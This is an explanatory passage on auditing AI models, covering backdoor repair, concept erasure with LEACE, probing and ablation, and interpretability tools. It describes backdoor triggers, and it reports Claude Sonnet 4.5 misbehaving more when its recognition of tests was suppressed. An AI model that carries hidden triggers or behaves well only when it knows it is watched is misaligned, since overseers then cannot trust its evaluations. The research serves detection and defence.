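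If the true function is only nearly linear, self-correction can also erase genuine exceptions. Suppose a tax rule is linear except for an exemption that applies to one return in a thousand. A model that applies the exemption correctly departs from the linear rule on those returns, just as a backdoored model departs from it on triggered inputs. The correction would replace both answers with the linear one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare a repair with a clean reference model instead of promising the true answer for every input. They define the repair as secure if its output is nearly the same as the reference model's, whether or not the original had a backdoor. The reference model must be accurate on average, and the attacker has no part in choosing it.

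Since a defender with enough trusted data could train a new model, repair is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training, and it can take far fewer. For example, cryptographers widely believe that no efficient method can learn a linear function over bits from random examples when some of the labels are wrong, but the task is easy for a defender who can query a mostly accurate model.

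### Beyond linear functions over bits

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to other functions, including small decision trees. If yes and no are written as +1 and −1, any function over bits is a weighted sum of the linear ones. The theorem covers functions in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. If the model is accurate enough, the attacker cannot shift any weight by more than τ/3. Weights that should be zero therefore stay at most τ/3 in size, and the others stay at least 2τ/3. The defender queries the model to find the large weights, then estimates their true values from trusted data to build a complete clean model.

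The required accuracy can be very high. For a decision tree that makes at most six yes-or-no tests on 64 input variables, τ is 1/32, and the theorem applies only if the original model is wrong on no more than about seven inputs in a million.

Functions of ordinary numbers need a different method. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, such as income and debt. Adding random amounts to an application could push it outside the possible range, where nobody has checked the model. The defender instead picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the application x, and extends the line through their scores to estimate the score for x. The two are chosen so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random application, and the attacker cannot have corrupted the scores of many of those.

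Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the original model is accurate to within 0.01 points on nearly all applications, the theorem guarantees the corrected score only to within 4 points. The attacker may still be able to choose the score within that margin. If the true labels contain only random noise, a second version of the method uses trusted data to prevent the attacker from pushing the score consistently up or down.

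No method can repair every kind of model this efficiently. If the true answers follow no pattern, the answers to other inputs give no information about the answer to x. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows a related limit for a defender who sees the whole model and checks each input for a trigger as it arrives. An efficient defence exists if the model belongs to an efficiently learnable class of functions. Under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general circuits of moderate size, even though the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger.

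### Why language models are different

No known equation gives the right answer to one prompt from the right answers to random prompts. Adding random bits to a question would turn it into gibberish, on which the model's accuracy is unknown. Many prompts also have more than one good answer, so the defender could not simply take a majority vote. Much of what a language model has to learn is exceptions, which a correction based on a simple rule would erase.

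The proof for self-correction works because each query, taken alone, is a random input unrelated to x. Rewordings of a prompt lack this property, so comparing the model's answers to them does not give the same guarantee. They stay close to the original prompt, and an attacker can corrupt all of them together. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, for example, one trigger was the year 2024, which any faithful rewording would keep. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same objection to randomised smoothing, a defence that combines a model's predictions for many inputs near x.

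Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They leave open whether common real-world tasks have a structure that would allow this kind of repair, and whether access to a model's weights would help.

### Success rates on known triggers

For language models, the usual evidence of a repair is a low attack success rate, meaning that few triggered prompts still produce the bad behaviour. In *Critical-CoT* (2026), defensive training reduced this rate from over 80% to below 1%. The researchers tested two triggers not used in that training, the characters "@_@" and the phrase "In arcane parlance". This is better evidence than a test on the training triggers, but two examples cannot represent every trigger an attacker might choose.

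*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) evaluates its defence on 218 instructions. A trigger that failed on all of them could still succeed on up to about 1.4% of similar instructions, and this bound applies only to that trigger. The bound for self-correction covers every input, including triggers nobody has thought of.

As with unlearning, a good result can also mean that the repair has damaged the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of one benchmark think evaluations rely too heavily on the attack success rate. Their benchmark also measures accuracy on clean inputs and how often the bad behaviour appears without the trigger.

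TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, combined the two concerns in one score. Its evaluators gave teams models to repair without saying which ones contained backdoors, and kept back the triggered inputs for the final test. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, define the score as

fidelity = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before × accuracy after / accuracy before

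A repair scores 0.5 if it halves the backdoor's success rate without reducing the model's accuracy, but also if it eliminates the backdoor and halves the accuracy, so success rate and accuracy need to be reported separately. In a late-2024 snapshot of results for language models, the best score was 0.52, whereas one method for image classifiers reached 0.94.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend that organisations also check where their models and data come from, filter inputs, and monitor the model's behaviour in use.

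## What evidence from inside a model shows about absence

An auditor with white-box access can look for an influence inside the model instead of waiting for it to appear in the answers. If a model's activations contain no information about an applicant's race, nothing the model computes from those activations alone can depend on race. It is hard to show that the information is gone, because it may be stored in a form the test cannot read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

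### Erasing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a chosen property, such as gender, can no longer be predicted from them. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, with a mathematical guarantee against linear predictors. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the activation's components, as most probes do. The paper proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average error than a constant guess, on any convex (bowl-shaped) measure of error, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Convex measures include the usual ones for training classifiers.

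The proof relies on the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, the predictor's average output is therefore the same for both, and any variation around that average only adds error.

For two groups, let d be the difference between their average activations, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. If Σ can be inverted, LEACE replaces each activation x with

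r(x) = x − d × [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

The two group averages differ by d before the edit. The formula subtracts amounts that also differ by d, so the averages match afterwards. Of all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change. The edit that reduced racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions similarly moved activations along a single direction, but did not guarantee equal averages.

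One experiment tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model. A classifier used BERT's activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. The researchers measured bias as the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed about two-thirds of the improvement.

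### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose one component of the activation is −1 or 1 for people in group A and −3 or 3 for people in group B, with all four values equally common. Both groups average zero. A linear predictor ax + b that should output 0 for group A and 1 for group B has a mean squared error of

5a² + ½b² + ½(1 − b)²

This is smallest when a is 0 and b is ½, so the best linear predictor ignores x and outputs ½ for everyone. But squaring x gives 1 for everyone in group A and 9 for everyone in group B, which separates the groups perfectly. Neural networks contain many nonlinear steps, so a later layer could make the same separation. Even without squaring, the rule "group B if x is above 2" is right for three of the four values, because the guarantee covers a predictor's average error and not every cut-off applied to its output.

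*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from all nonlinear predictors without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Information can also remain within subgroups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In their data, 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They prove that when two properties are associated like this, the average summaries for patients with and without a tube cannot match both overall and within each diagnosis unless the summaries lose their linear signal for the diagnosis.

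A simplified example shows why. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without have a collapsed lung, and that a collapsed lung raises a score by 10 points. Without any further adjustment, patients with a tube would average 6 points more. To equalise the averages, the edit has to lower their scores relative to everyone else's:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
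| Tube | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| No tube | 16 | 6 | 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 |

A linear probe trained on all patients would find nothing, but among patients with a collapsed lung, a score of 10 means a tube and a score of 16 means none. The results on real X-rays were similar. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited summaries was worse at detecting tubes than somebody who guessed from the diagnosis alone, yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit that compared the attacker only with this guess would have passed the edit. He and his colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. Their result may also explain why the gender gap returned in the BERT experiment, since that gap compares women and men within the same profession.

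A probe can also fail to find information for a trivial reason. As He and colleagues point out, a linear probe will perform at chance by construction if an auditor trains and tests it on the data used to fit LEACE. The probe is informative only on new data, where the group averages match approximately.

### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model still predicted words correctly. Their removal method, which predates LEACE, was to train a linear probe, delete the directions it relied on, and repeat this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of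 random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
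| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe accurately identified where phrases began, but removing this information did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not correlated with the effect of removal. An auditor who finds information about race in a model's activations has therefore not yet shown that race affects the decision.

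The last row of the table is much weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins the model whichever ones the researcher chooses. More precise erasure can also change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment at each layer, it removed 17 dimensions where the older method had removed 360, and the largest effect appeared in layer 11 instead of layer 6.

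The result for phrases has limits too. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-boundary information only from the last layer, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The model could also see the words it was predicting. When they hid those words, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after the removal, and to 57.5% after a random removal. Whether phrase boundaries count as unused therefore depends on the task, the layer and how large a drop in accuracy is treated as negligible.

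A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. For example, a linear probe could not separate the values −1 and 1 from −3 and 3, even if the next layer squared them and based the decision on the result.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in more detail between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. In September 2026 the researchers studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two rankings shared only 2 of their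 top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

They then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation h:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. Each set in the table has 16 features. The shift in the probe's reading is relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
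| Contributing most to the probe's reading, taking activity into account | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model's choice | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 features high on both lists, 27% of answers changed. The features most aligned with the probe moved its reading about three times as much as the 16 features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. A developer who removed the probe-aligned features might see the reading drop and report success while most of the influence remained. An edit could also change many answers while barely affecting the reading.

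The problem was how the features were chosen, because the probe's direction did affect the model's answers. Deleting the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and features chosen with their activity taken into account had nearly the same effect. But changing a model's answers does not necessarily make it honest. In a test of 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False", only 4 switched the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly this one probe, at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

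### Comparing a reading with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks have a similar problem. Many of them produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

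The paper recommends running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

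Probes succeed on random networks because the input already contains much of the information and random layers pass some of it on. If a probe predicts race no better from a hiring model than from a random network, training may have added nothing to the signal, but the model can still carry information about race from the input, such as a name on a résumé. A random network is therefore a suitable reference for the claim that a model learned to compute something. For a claim that a developer has removed information about race, the probe's accuracy should be compared with guessing, and a non-significant difference is not enough to establish the claim.

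### Why ablation can miss an influence

Ablation is a more direct test of use than probing, but deleting a part of the model and seeing no change does not show that the part had no influence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting A by setting it to 0 does not change the output, because B still copies X, and deleting only B has no effect because A still copies X. Deleting one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither has any influence, although deleting both makes the output 0 whatever X is.

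Large models also contain redundant routes. The paper cites earlier work on a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model compensated when researchers ablated parts that seemed important. In the small example, a researcher can still show that A can affect the output by setting A to 1 when X is 0, which changes the output from 0 to 1. But in a large model, the redundant routes may vary with the context, and the researcher may not know which parts to change.

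Effects can also cancel out, as they did between groups of applicants in the hiring tests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that were high on both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Anyone who tested only the full set would have underestimated its features' influence.

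An ablation can also overstate an influence by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *LEACE* measured this by removing part-of-speech information at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The researchers fitted the edits one layer at a time, because editing one layer changes the activations in all later ones. The unedited model needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text (fewer is better), and deleting random directions did not change this. LEACE raised the figure to 1.73. An older method, which ignores correlations between components, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Both methods removed the same property, so much of the damage from the older one must have come from disturbing other information.

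Such damage can also make a neutralisation look successful, as it could have in the hiring study, where the simpler edit left two models unable to give valid answers. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that every answer was still "True" or "False" after the ablation. They also measured how much of the activation they had removed. The 16 features that were high on both lists accounted for 5.7% of its size. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but changed fewer answers, so the size of the disturbance alone could not explain the difference.

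### When an empty reading proves absence

In October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved a general limit on what internal readings can show. Let φ(s) be the activation that an input s produces, and p the probe. If

p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂))

then the two activations must differ, because the same activation would give the same reading. The reverse does not hold. If the readings match, the activations may be the same, or the probe may have discarded the difference between them. A probe that reports only the first component, for instance, gives the same reading for (3, 5) and (3, 9).

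A probe's failure to detect a property proves that the property is absent only if the probe gives a different reading for every different activation the model can produce. Ordinary probes don't meet this requirement. A linear probe, for example, reduces thousands of numbers to one, so many different activations give the same reading. A probe that kept every difference would meet it, but would also react to differences unrelated to the property being tested. Its result would still cover only the activations it read, and the model could carry the information to its answer through other positions or layers.

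Mahran shows that a new probe adds information only when it distinguishes two inputs that none of the others can tell apart. Ten linear probes that rely on nearly the same direction may reveal little more than one, but a probe that squares the activations could separate groups that all ten miss.

Mahran proves that behavioural tests have a similar limit. They can show that a model makes a distinction, but they cannot show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. This shared limit complicates Seth and Sankarapu's argument that internal evidence is needed because behaviour cannot rule out hidden objectives. Internal evidence may reveal things that behaviour does not, but finding nothing inside a model does not prove absence any more than passing behavioural tests does.

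The theorem concerns proof, so when a probe detects no influence, that result can still count as evidence of absence if positive controls show that the probe usually detects influences of the same kind.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. METR raised this concern about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The reference decision is what the model would do if it took the situation to be real. Asking the model is a poor way to find this out, because the question may reveal the test.

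In 2025 Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests from influencing its behaviour in them. Its researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguished test-like text from realistic text. They suppressed those directions while the model worked through test scenarios, and compared the results with those from control directions. With some of the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

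The control directions are essential to this inference because pushing activations in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. An increase in misbehaviour is evidence of test awareness only if it exceeds the increase that comparable control directions produce. Even then, a direction that separates tests from ordinary use may also carry related information, such as whether a story seems implausible or a request seems suspicious. Suppressing it could therefore make the model less cautious in real situations too.

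If behaviour had not changed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the researchers might have missed some of the directions that represent test awareness, or other parts of the model might have compensated. Researchers could add a positive control by training a model to misbehave except when it recognises a test, then checking whether the same suppression exposes the misbehaviour. As with other planted behaviours, the result might not hold for test awareness that arises in ordinary training.

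Anthropic has continued to use internal tools on questions of this kind. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites the system cards (the reports Anthropic publishes with its models) for Sonnet 4.5 and for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. It lists unspoken test awareness, reasoning about the grader and unexpressed negative emotions among the subjects Anthropic examines with these tools in the cards. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the tools, and Anthropic hedges most of the examples in the cards for this reason.

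### Scoring tools by their predictions

Internal tools have a better record when researchers know what is there to find. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truthfulness probe that separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model had been told to answer deceptively. Internal tools have also exposed secrets that researchers planted, such as a word that a model was trained to hide. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method that successfully found the word by reading the concepts active just before the model answers and flagging any that appear nowhere in the conversation.

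That strategy works because the planted secret stands out. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the related concept would not stand out there. In AuditBench, too, white-box tools helped mainly with the planted behaviours that were easiest to expose.

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues introduced a way to score tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their software, CHIVE, runs a model on a large set of prompts, many from real users, and looks for surprising answers. An AI investigator then edits the prompt, and the software measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function that returns a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because two of the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error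 occurred once in 30 answers.

These experiments provide questions with known answers. A second AI system, the predictor, receives the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by at most 15. A tool is useful by this measure if the predictor predicts better with it than with the conversation alone.

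Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. None improved the predictions for either of two target models, and this held for predictors from three AI companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

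The test did not cover ablation or other interventions, because a predictor that could change the activations would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviours whose cause someone could isolate by editing the prompt. Ablation may therefore be more useful than these results suggest, and improved reading tools may do better on the same questions.

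Some people hope that models could learn to explain themselves instead. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, the models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a new source. But each of two small models learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well as its own, so the training gave no evidence that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

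For behaviours like the error with "max" and "min", anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and count the errors. A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. Internal tools would be most valuable for behaviours that no clean edit can test, such as unspoken test awareness. But these tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to be cautious about their results for those behaviours.
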